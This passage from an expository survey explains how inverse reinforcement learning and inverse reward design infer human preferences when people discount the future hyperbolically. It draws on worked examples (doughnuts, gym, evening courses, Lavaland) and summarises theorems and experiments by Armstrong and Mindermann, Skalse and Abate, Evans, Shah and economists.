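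These results hold for any programming language in which such small changes are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible pair must include a great deal of information that the policy does not determine, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and experimenters have persuaded some participants to change their minds. The conjecture seems plausible, but even if it were false, we could not use simplicity to distinguish R from −R.

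The paper also covers some possible fixes to the simplicity criterion. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no real difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd pairs, but a mixture of them can still meet that requirement.

On this view, the learner needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about which reward functions are plausible or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply it. One example is "people err only at random". Another is "choosing in advance brings no pleasure of its own", which would rule out the second doughnut account. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

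Evidence from inside the decision-maker might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has to call or fold against Bob. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If she instead reads Bob's manner and calls when she expects to lose, she may be trying to flatter him with a big win. She makes the same call either way, but her reasoning differs. To use this kind of evidence with a real person, a researcher would have to know what the person's brain states represent, which is a hard problem.

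The choice of planner also affects how much an AI system interferes. If the system treats a person as imperfectly rational, it can expect to achieve more of the inferred reward by taking the decision away from them. It has this reason to interfere under the first doughnut account but not under the second, in which the person already chooses well.

### When the learner knows how the person discounts

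The absurd pairs are a problem only for a learner that allows for any planner, and no working algorithm does. Skalse and Abate study the opposite extreme. Their learner is given the person's whole policy, discount function and amount of noise, and whether the person is naive, sophisticated or resolute, as in the gym example. It has to infer only the reward function.

As with Bradley–Terry scores, a noisily rational choice depends only on differences in value, so adding 5 to the value of every action in a state doesn't change how likely the person is to choose each one. Skalse and Abate prove, for sophisticated people (theorem 6) and naive people (theorem 7), that two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if switching between them changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, which can differ from state to state. Researchers call such a change potential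 shaping. The learner can thus find out how much better one action is than another in a given state, by the person's own discounting, but not how good it is to be in that state.

This ambiguity is harmless if the AI system plans exactly as the person does, with the same discount function and the same naivety or sophistication. All the candidate reward functions then lead to the same choices, but these include the person's lapses. The ambiguity matters when the system is supposed to plan better than the person.

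Suppose someone can join an evening course or stay at home, and staying at home is worth 0. Joining has a reward of −2 today, for the effort, and 3 tomorrow. With the discount function 1/(1 + t), the person values joining at −2 + 3/2 = −0.5 and usually stays at home. If today's reward rises by 1 and tomorrow's falls by 2, this value doesn't change, because the person gives half weight to tomorrow. The table shows this version and two others, with their value to the person and to a system that discounts exponentially.

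| Reward today | Reward tomorrow | Value to the person | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

The person behaves identically in all four rows. A system that plans with γ = 0.9 would sign them up in the first two and keep them at home in the last two.

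Theorem 9 generalises this example. In nearly every environment, and for any true reward function, there is a second reward function under which the person would behave in the same way but an exponential planner would follow a different policy. The environment only has to contain a state that the agent's actions make more or less likely. Skalse and Abate construct the second function by adding x to the reward for entering some state and subtracting x/D(1) one step later, where D(1) is the weight the person gives to a reward one step away. The theorem covers naive, sophisticated and resolute people.

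The guarantee of ambiguity has one exception, when the planner's γ equals D(1). For the discount function 1/(1 + t), D(1) is 1/2, so the exception applies only to an exponential planner with γ = 0.5, as in the last column of the table. If each step is a day, such a planner would ignore almost everything more than a week away, like the earlier learner that fitted the same factor.

Even this planner is not safe in every environment. The person gives a reward two steps away a weight of 1/3, while the planner gives it a weight of 1/4. Adding 1 to the immediate reward of one option and 3 to the reward of another option two steps later does not change how the person compares them. The planner, however, now values the second option 0.25 less relative to the first. This is the idea behind theorem 8: if two discount functions differ at any delay that can occur, the same kind of ambiguity arises in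 some environment.

This difficulty can arise even when the person's preferences are consistent over time. A system that planned with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 would face it with a person whose γ was 0.9. But the system could plan with γ = 0.9 instead, and its choices would stay consistent over time. No single γ matches a hyperbolic discounter at every delay. The system could adopt the person's hyperbolic weights, but it would then have to decide whether to keep to its first plan or reconsider each day, and the person's preferences don't settle that choice.

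The theorems cover only tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, partly because the hyperbolic weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so the value of an endless stream of rewards may be undefined. It is also still unknown exactly how much a resolute person's behaviour leaves undetermined about their reward function. Such a person's values depend on the date, even though the reward function in this setting cannot.

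Theorem 9 also proves only that a misleading reward function exists, and a learner with a good prior might never pick it. If the learner has outside evidence that the effort of an evening course is about 2 for most people, it will favour the second row of the table, which is correct. Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL alone is not enough to characterise the preferences of people who discount in this way. That follows if "alone" means without information from sources other than the person's policy.

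### When the learner has the discounting wrong

Learners usually have to guess the discount function. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked how wrong a behavioural model can be before the learner may infer a reward function with the wrong optimal policies. They found that noisy rationality is a fairly forgiving assumption. The learner gets the optimal policies right as long as, in every state, the person takes the best action more often than any other. The errors don't have to follow the usual formula, and the learner doesn't have to know how large they are.

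Present bias can violate this condition. In the gym example, the noisy naive agent takes the wrong action 73 per cent of the time if going to the gym is best. A learner that assumes noisy rationality then loses its guarantee, however much data it collects.

Skalse and Abate also consider a person who discounts exponentially, but with a different γ from the one the learner assumes. They prove that the learner again loses the guarantee in any environment where actions affect what happens next. This holds for every behavioural model insensitive to potential shaping, including all the standard ones. They found the result surprising because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

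The result concerns exact agreement, though. If the assumed γ is close to the true one, the researchers expect the learned reward function to lead to similar policies. A longer work, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments in which a wrong behavioural model caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. In some tasks, γ makes no difference. For instance, if only one transition from one state to another carries any reward, the best policy is the same whatever the discount factor, and the proof no longer applies.

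### How economists identify discount rates

Economists have faced the same problem for decades. Their dynamic discrete choice models resemble noisy rationality in that a person picks the option with the highest value, counting future consequences and a random term. Economists try to infer the person's utility function, which corresponds to the reward function, and the discount factor from the person's choices. Building on work by John Rust, Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that choices alone do not determine the discount factor, because for any value of it, some utility function fits the data perfectly.

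Economists often assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) examines a common alternative, the exclusion restriction, which assumes that some fact changes what an option will be worth later without changing what it is worth now. For example, the expected resale price of a textbook doesn't affect how useful the book is this term. If students buy more readily when they expect a higher resale price, they must care about the future, and the size of the response indicates how much. Other researchers have used regulations that change the future cost of a technology, or the expected quality of games not yet released for a console.

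Abbring and Daljord prove that one such restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, possibly more than one (leaving aside values very close to 1). Many economists had supposed that it determined a single value, which is true for some problems, including those in which the person only decides when to stop.

Magnac and Thesmar had earlier found a different restriction that always gives one answer if the data vary enough. But it requires two situations to match on an awkward comparison between sequences of choices, which is hard to check in practice. Abbring and Daljord complain that applied researchers often cite this result to support the simpler kind of restriction, for which it does not hold.

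Present bias adds a second unknown, β, to the standard discount factor δ. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study sophisticated people with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. They prove that for any β and δ, some utility function explains the choices. Two exclusion restrictions usually reduce the possibilities to a finite number of pairs. In practice, the data determine the product βδ well but the separate values poorly, because the two parameters have nearly the same effect on these choices. They found this even in simulations of a simple three-period model in which the true pair was the only solution.

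The weakness matters because an exponential discounter with γ = 0.7 and a present-biased person with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 have the same product. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking instead for preference reversals or for people willing to restrict their own future options. As far as they knew, nobody had yet formally used such willingness to identify a model of this type.

Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, reaches a more optimistic result for sophisticated people with a fixed final date. Tsubota proves that changes in their choice probabilities over time uniquely determine β, δ and the utility function. This doesn't contradict Abbring and colleagues, whose theorem allows utility to differ freely from one period to the next. Tsubota must restrict that freedom in some way to get a unique answer.

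Researchers also dispute whether choices can identify a model of people who only partly foresee their reversals. In 2015, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang claimed to have proved that exclusion restrictions identify such a model, and they used the model to study women's decisions about mammograms. Abbring and Daljord replied that the main claim has no implications for whether the model is identified, and that the main proof is incorrect and incomplete. They did not conclude that the model can't be identified, and Abbring and colleagues think it may be. Abbring and colleagues also think that a similar model in a later study of welfare benefits is identified.

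A small example shows which extra observations help. Suppose an office worker can take a short break or a long one, and chooses according to the noisy-rationality formula with α = 1. When the only alternative is to keep working, the worker takes an immediate short break 88 per cent of the time and an immediate long break 95 per cent. If the breaks have no later consequences, discounting does not affect these choices, so the learner can infer values of about 2 for the short break and 3 for the long one.

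Next, the worker chooses between a short break now and a long one tomorrow, and takes the short one 62 per cent of the time. The difference in value is therefore about 0.5, so 2 − 3βδ = 0.5, and βδ = 0.5. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 would choose this way, and so would a present-biased person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. A million more choices of the same kind would only make the estimate of βδ more precise.

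A binding choice made a day ahead can distinguish the exponential discounter from the present-biased person. Suppose the worker chooses today between a short break tomorrow and a long one the day after. For the exponential discounter, the short break is better by 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25, so they choose it 56 per cent of the time. The present-biased person gives both breaks a weight of 0.5, so the short one is worse by 0.5 and they choose it only 38 per cent of the time.

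This works only if the learner assumes that a break is equally pleasant on any day and that making a patient plan isn't enjoyable in itself. Without the second assumption, the learner can't rule out an exponential discounter who gets 0.75 units of pleasure from planning to wait, because that person would also choose the short break 38 per cent of the time. This is the same problem as in the doughnut example. The exclusion restriction that solves it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

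The learner could also find out whether the worker would give something up to make the choice binding. A sophisticated worker might, but a naive one would see no need, so a refusal wouldn't rule out bias. A worker who did give something up would still be acting on the preferences they had a day in advance. This would show that they expected to change their mind, but not that the learner should satisfy the earlier preference.

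## Inverse reward design: learning from a goal that someone wrote down

A developer can write a reward function by hand instead of having the system infer one from choices. The function lists what the system should seek or avoid and how much each thing counts. People usually write such goals before the moment of temptation, which might help them avoid present bias, but they also leave things out and set the wrong weights. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, much as IRL treats behaviour. This method is called inverse reward design (IRD).

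### How IRD works

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that works well on maps of that terrain. The robot later meets lava, which her function doesn't penalise. If it maximises the function as written, it may drive straight through the lava.

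The function Alice wrote is the proxy reward, what she wants is the true reward, and her maps are the training environment. On those maps, a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same routes as hers, so her proxy gives no evidence about whether she minds lava. It does give evidence about grass, because a different weight on grass could have changed the robot's route.

IRD assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, judged by the true reward. Each route ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, and a reward function is a list of weights w on those features. The probability that a designer with true weights w\* writes the proxy w̃ for the training environment M is

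P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(α E[w\* · φ(ξ)]),

where the average is over the routes the robot takes in M when it follows w̃. This is noisy rationality again, with whole reward functions in place of actions. Here α, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as β, sets how good the designer is at the job. When it is high, the designer almost always finds a proxy that produces nearly the best possible behaviour.

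To infer w\*, the robot multiplies this probability by a prior and obtains a distribution over true rewards. An exact calculation would require planning a route for every proxy the designer might have written. One approximation uses only a sample of proxies. In another, the robot computes how it would behave in training under the proxy, treats this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it α times, and runs IRL on those demonstrations. The second approximation shows that the written numbers matter only through the behaviour they produce in training.

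Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a shortcut across one cell of lava saves time worth 4, and weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava are equally likely. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. But a robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because the shortcut is worth −6 if the weight is −10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample reward functions from the distribution and use them for worst-case planning. The zero of a reward scale is arbitrary, and moving it can change which option has the best worst case, so the method needs a reference point. In their tests, comparing each option with the robot's average behaviour in training worked best, and it leads the robot to try to repeat that behaviour when it is uncertain.

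### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested IRD on simulated grid maps they called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They compared how often a robot using IRD and a robot that took the proxy literally entered lava cells.

In the two simpler versions, the robot could recognise each terrain directly. One tested whether it would avoid lava that the designer had not thought about. In the other, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. IRD treated reward functions based on either sensor as equally likely, and the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. It reliably avoided the lava in both versions.

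The two harder versions had no feature for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, and the designer's rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted these rewards directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains, the results resembled those in the simpler versions. When they first trained a classifier to label each cell as one of the three terrains, every method did worse, partly because the classifier was likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target.

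These experiments involved no human designers. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the simpler versions and set them by hand in the harder ones. The robot also avoids anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving this.

### Delayed consequences

The formula allows for random mistakes by the designer but not for a consistent bias about time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leave systematic errors to future work. Their tasks last a fixed number of steps, and a reward counts the same at every step. How IRD would handle a present-biased designer depends on whether the delayed consequences appear in training.

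Suppose Alice writes a reward function for an assistant that buys her snacks. As before, a doughnut brings pleasure worth 4 and causes harm worth 7 a day later, so it is worth −3 if delay doesn't matter. She tests the assistant in a simulation that ends each evening, before any harm appears. The assistant buys doughnuts, and Alice sees nothing wrong.

Every weight on the harm would have led to the same behaviour in this simulation, so IRD leaves that weight as uncertain as it was before. If the assistant can foresee the harm once it is in use, and the harm outweighs the pleasure under some of the sampled reward functions, a cautious planner will refuse the doughnut. An assistant that took the proxy literally would keep buying doughnuts. IRD therefore helps here without a theory of present bias.

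This works only if the assistant plans further ahead in use than it did in training. If it still plans one day at a time, it will ignore the harm. The same caution applies to delayed benefits. Suppose an exercise session takes effort worth 16 today and brings a benefit of 30 after the simulation has ended. If one of the sampled reward functions gives that benefit no weight, the cautious assistant will advise staying at home, as a present-biased person might.

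IRD does worse if the simulation includes the harm but Alice discounts it. Suppose she judges the simulated day as if it were happening now and gives tomorrow's harm half its weight. The doughnut then seems worth 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 to her, and she writes a proxy that makes the assistant buy it. For simplicity, suppose she could have written only one other proxy, under which the assistant doesn't buy it. The learner initially assigns equal probability to two possible true rewards, one that counts the harm in full and one that gives it half weight. The table shows the probability it assigns to the half-weight reward after seeing her proxy.

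| Assumed reliability of the designer (α) | Probability that the harm counts for half |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 99.7% |

The more skilled the learner assumes Alice is, the more confidently it treats her discounting as a real preference. Worst-case planning might still protect her at α = 1, because a large sample of reward functions would probably include some in which the harm counts in full. At high values of α, the sample probably wouldn't include any.

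The assistant's choice also depends on the reference point. If it compares each option with buying nothing, buying the doughnut is worth −3 in the worst case, so it refuses. If it compares each option with what it did in training, which was to buy, then buying is worth 0. Not buying is worth 3 if the harm counts in full but −0.5 if it counts for half, so the cautious choice is to buy. The reference point that worked best in Lavaland would therefore make the assistant repeat Alice's mistake.

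### Writing the goal in advance

Alice might do better by writing the goal before the doughnut is within reach. If she discounts by 1/(1 + t), with t in days, the weight of the harm relative to the pleasure depends on how far ahead she writes:

| When she writes the goal | Harm comes 1 day after the pleasure | Harm comes 30 days after the pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 1 day ahead | 0.67 | 0.06 |
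| 7 days ahead | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| 30 days ahead | 0.97 | 0.51 |

She will reject the doughnut if the relative weight is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Writing the goal a day ahead is enough if the harm comes the next day, but she has to write it more than 39 days ahead if the harm comes a month later. Discounting this steep is extreme, but any hyperbolic discounter has to write the goal further ahead to judge slower harms fairly. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, writing it any time in advance is enough, because β then reduces the pleasure and the harm equally.

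Simulating long-term effects and tuning a penalty for them take work now, while the benefit comes later. A designer with a deadline may keep planning to do this work next week, like the naive agent who buys a gym membership. If the designer doesn't simulate the long term at all, IRD at least leaves the system uncertain. But if the simulation shows the harm and the designer ignores it, IRD treats the neglect as a preference.

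Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues (2019) studied a similar choice in *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*. They asked 33 developers at two Greek software companies to imagine having a spare week. The developers could build a planned feature or spend the time on a software library with a 60 per cent chance of saving work later. For projects lasting from one to ten years, the developers gave the smallest saving that would make them choose the library. Most wanted a larger saving for longer projects, and the implied annual discount rates generally fell as projects got longer.

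This is weak evidence of present bias, because the study didn't test for reversals and some answers may have had little to do with impatience. One developer wanted the library to break even "at least over every year", a rule that would look like discounting even in a patient person. Becker and colleagues also cite a finding that developers were more willing to recommend fixing long-term problems in someone else's project. A designer may likewise be more far-sighted about whether other people should eat doughnuts than about writing the reward.

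More direct evidence that designers make systematic mistakes about time comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). The experts in the study typically wrote reward functions by judging separately how good each action was in each situation. A reinforcement learning system maximises the total reward over time, so a function that looks sensible step by step can specify the wrong task. Booth and colleagues call the experts' strategy myopic, though it isn't the same as giving later rewards less weight.

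Designers can also put too much weight on the future. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers reward functions that score a step towards a goal as if it were valuable in itself. In a version of its example, reaching a goal gives a reward of 20, but the agent must first pass through a halfway point with a reward of −1, and after each success it waits about 100 steps for another chance. Pursuing the goal gives a total reward of 19 in about 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the halfway point a reward of +1, the agent can collect 1 per step by staying there for ever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

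IRD offers some protection against this error, because its inference depends on the behaviour a proxy produces in training. If the robot got stuck halfway in a test, Alice would notice and change the function. If the robot could not stop halfway in the training environment, the faulty function would work well there, and IRD would still allow that the halfway point might have no value of its own.

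This protection depends on someone checking the behaviour. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a language model writes extra reward code to match a user's stated preferences. If the user never watches the resulting behaviour in a training environment, IRD's main assumption may not hold, even if the user's description was accurate.

### More questions and more environments

Because one proxy leaves much open, later researchers have looked for ways to get more information from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system repeatedly asks the designer which of a small set of reward functions produces the best behaviour in training. It chooses the questions it expects to learn most from, including some that compare two poor options.

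Their example is a flight-booking assistant. Its designer would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight but forgets to penalise such flights, because the best flight in training is a daytime one. The system then asks the designer to choose between a reward function that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight. The designer chooses the second, so the overnight penalty must be more than $2.

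After as few as five answers, small questions led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary IRD did, both in simulations with 100 flights and 20 features and in a navigation task. Choosing the questions carefully improved decisions further. However, Mindermann and colleagues generated the answers with the same random-error formula that the learner assumed, so they didn't test what happens when designers are biased. Their method also can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training, such as harm that comes after the simulation ends.

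A present-biased designer could mislead the system in the flight example. The tiredness comes the day after the flight, and someone who gives it half its weight would pay only $1.50 to avoid it. They would choose the $6 flight, and the system would infer that the penalty is less than $2. Further questions would not correct this if the designer gave the tiredness half its weight every time. In the doughnut example with α = 1, each further answer of the same kind typically multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong reward by about 3.5, so after ten answers the learner gives that reward a probability of almost 1. Mindermann and colleagues warn that overestimating the designer's accuracy can lead to overfitting.

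*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which designers write a separate reward function for each training environment. The system then looks for a single true reward that would explain them all. In studies with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm, this took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing a single function for all the environments, and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. The method worked best when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features.

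The participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, because the researchers showed them the behaviour to aim for. The results therefore show that the method helps people express a goal, but not that it helps them choose a good one. The method assumes that mistakes in different environments are independent. If a designer discounts the same harm in five environments, the learner counts that repeated mistake as five separate pieces of evidence.

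Separate environments could still help reveal discounting. Suppose the same harm comes after one day in one environment and after 30 days in another. With the discount function 1/(1 + t), a designer who judges both harms at the start would write rewards that treat the second as about a fifteenth as important as the first. Ratner and colleagues' method would try to fit a single weight to both rewards. A learner that modeled discounting could account for the difference, but it would still need a normative assumption to decide whether the designer really cares less about later harm.

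No published extension of IRD appears to include such a discount function. Like IRD, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the designer's true reward as unknown and the proxy as an approximation to it. *The Alignment Auditor* uses Bayesian IRL to infer a distribution over a language model's objectives and narrows that distribution with successive rounds of evidence.

### When a written plan conflicts with observed choices

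A system may have both a goal that a person wrote down and a record of what that person did. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a person who asks for avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have asked for toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to cake in moments of weakness. At least one of the rewards inferred from her request and her behavior is wrong, but the system doesn't know which.

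Multiplying the probabilities from the two sources, as Bayesian methods normally do, works badly here. The reward functions that are likely under one source are very unlikely under the other, so none fits both, and the result may be meaningless. Adding the two rewards instead makes the result depend on their scales. If the plan gives cake a value of −3 and the observed choices give it +0.5, the total is −2.5 and the system never serves cake. If the reward from the observed choices happens to be on a scale ten times larger, the total is +2 and the system serves cake every time.

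Krasheninnikov and colleagues combine behaviours instead, in a method called multitask inverse reward design (MIRD):

1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours, each with probability b of following the first reward and otherwise following the second.
3. Use IRL to find one reward function that explains the whole set.
4. Repeat with new values of b to build up a distribution.

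They prove that following any reward function from this distribution gives at least as much expected true reward as following the worse of the two original reward functions. For the dieter, this means the system does no worse than one that always follows either the plan or the lapses, whichever is worse.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated kitchen, together with a planner that avoids closing off options that might matter later. The system could turn flour into dough and then into cake or toast, or turn it directly into pasta. One reward favoured toast and the other favoured cake, usually less strongly. The best action was to make dough and then stop until the system had more information. Adding the rewards always led to toast. The stronger reward determined the outcome least often under MIRD and a variant of it, though with these methods the system sometimes did nothing.

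MIRD can also rule out a compromise. In another test, pasta was worth 1 under both rewards, while cake was worth 3 under one and toast was worth 3 under the other. Neither reward alone would lead to pasta, so MIRD used up the flour to make dough. The variant, which can take the weight of each food from either source, kept the flour. A dieter whose plan and lapses both leave room for a small treat might prefer the variant, but it is less decisive when both original rewards lead to the same behavior.

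A system that stops after making the dough still has to ask the dieter what to make. The dieter may answer "toast" if asked on Friday and "cake" if asked on Saturday. Krasheninnikov and colleagues deliberately leave open which reward is the true one, so their method gives no reason to prefer either answer.

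## Experiments that infer the bias and the preference together

A dieter who asks for toast and then takes cake may have only one set of preferences. Hyperbolic discounting could produce both the request and the choice, and a learner that accounted for it could reasonably treat the cake as a lapse. But the learner observes only behaviour, so it has to infer the preferences and the bias together. Researchers have tested this mainly on simulated people, because they can then compare the inferred preferences with the ones they programmed.

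### A planner with the bias built in

Evans and colleagues started from the noisy-rationality formula and made the value of an action depend on a delay d, the number of steps between now and the moment of acting:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(α EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

U(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and k sets how steeply the agent discounts. The last term averages over the next state, s′, and the action a′ that the agent expects to take there. Setting d to 0 gives the agent's actual choices.

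Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict their later self's action, a′. A naive agent uses P(a′ | s′, d + 1), as if its later self would still weigh everything from today's standpoint. A sophisticated agent uses P(a′ | s′, 0), which is how its later self will choose. This is why only the naive agent in the gym example expects to exercise.

Evans and colleagues applied this to an agent, Alice, looking for lunch on a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain, D1 and D2. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café, but when she reaches D2 she goes in. A time-consistent agent would have no reason to do this. It would go to D1, which is closer, if it preferred a doughnut, and walk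 past D2 if it preferred the café.

A made-up example shows how naivety explains it. A doughnut is worth 8 on arrival and −6 a step later, the café is worth 2 on arrival and 6 a step later, and k = 1. D1 is four steps from the start, D2 is five and the café is eight. The table shows what each is worth to Alice.

| | D1 | D2 | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| One step from D2 | – | 2.00 | 1.40 |

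Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She foresees that she would stop at D2 if she took the short route, so she takes a longer one that avoids it. If that route has ten steps, the café is worth 2/11 + 6/12 = 0.68 to her at the start, which is still more than D1 is worth. Without the longer route, she would go straight to D1.

To infer preferences from such routes, the learner considers agents that differ in their rewards, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, their values of k and α, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or don't discount at all. It starts with uniform probabilities and computes how well each combination explains the route. The two main explanations for Alice's route are that she makes a lot of random errors, or that she is naive and prefers the café to doughnuts, but not by enough to resist D2. In the example, the second explanation requires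 the café's later reward to be between about 3.8 and 9.6. Below that range she would have gone to D1, and above it she would have walked past D2.

Beth's route is ambiguous too. If the noodle shop is closed, she may have headed there without knowing that and then settled for the café. So the learner has to consider her beliefs as well as her preferences and how she discounts future rewards.

More observations can help. In another example, the same agent has lunch three times, choosing doughnuts twice and the café once, by Beth's long route. A model that allows for time inconsistency gave a probability of only 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05), or odds of about 1.4 to 1, that the agent prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the detour as random error. The probability that the agent prefers the café rises if the learner initially assumes that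 large random errors are unlikely, so it depends partly on how erratic the designer thinks people are.

### How observers explain the same choices

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the routes. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate information about the restaurants and had already seen it go to the café on two earlier trips. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3, with giving in to temptation rated highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

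The second experiment omitted the earlier trips and the assurance that the agent was well informed. Thirty-one people wrote explanations of Alice's route and 40 of Beth's. They now mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also rated temptation lower, because temptation explains the routes only if the rewards fall within a narrow range. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations, but this was an easy test, since the only remaining category was "other".

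In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54 per cent inferred that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give a 95 per cent margin of 7 points, and an even split is within that margin. For 50 yes-or-no answers, 7 points is about one standard error, so the margin should probably be about 14. The result still counts against the idea that people simply infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most often, because then nearly everyone would have answered doughnuts.

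Matching observers' judgements doesn't prove that the model has correctly inferred what an agent wants. Observers who believe that everyone secretly wants to eat healthily will attribute every doughnut purchase to temptation, and a model that matches their judgements will be wrong in the same cases. Evans and colleagues themselves call for an alternative to human judgement as the standard for testing such algorithms.

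### Learning the bias from examples

Building hyperbolic discounting into the planner can lead a learner to infer the wrong preferences if the person has a different bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that she can write it again.

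Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Given the rewards, the learner can train the network to plan as the person does. It can then adjust the rewards on a new map until the network's policy matches the person's.

The simulated people moved around random 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Each learner received 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues scored each learner by planning optimally for the reward it inferred, then measuring how much of the maximum true reward this plan collected.

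Behaviour alone is consistent with any reward function, so the learners needed extra assumptions. All of them assumed that a person plans the same way on every map. One learner also received the true rewards for 7,000 of the maps and had to infer the rest. Another received no rewards, but started with a network trained to plan optimally, on the assumption that people are close to rational. For comparison, the researchers used networks that assumed perfect or noisy rationality throughout. They also tested an exact planner that assumed near-perfect rationality, to see how much accuracy they lost by using networks.

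The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward each learner obtained. The ranges cover two ways of training the learner that received no rewards.

| Simulated person | Network, assumes perfect rationality | Network, assumes noisy rationality | Learns bias, some rewards known | Learns bias, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes near-perfect rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, no noise | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 84.6–87.5 | 96.1 |
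| Sophisticated, no noise | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 83.6–87.9 | 96.7 |
| Unbiased, noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 88.4–91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8–82.5 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0–80.1 | 48.0 |

For noisy naive people, learning the bias gave 98.5 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 52.8 and 77.3 per cent for the two fixed assumptions. But this learner had the true rewards for seven maps out of eight. Without those rewards, learning the bias was hardly better than assuming noisy rationality.

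In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah called the version with known rewards "unrealistic in practice". Filan suggested that experimenters could come closer to knowing the rewards by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so on the usual theory they are twice as good as one, however much the person values the prize. An experimenter could then offer tickets at different dates and estimate the discounting separately. This would still assume that people discount tickets and doughnuts in the same way.

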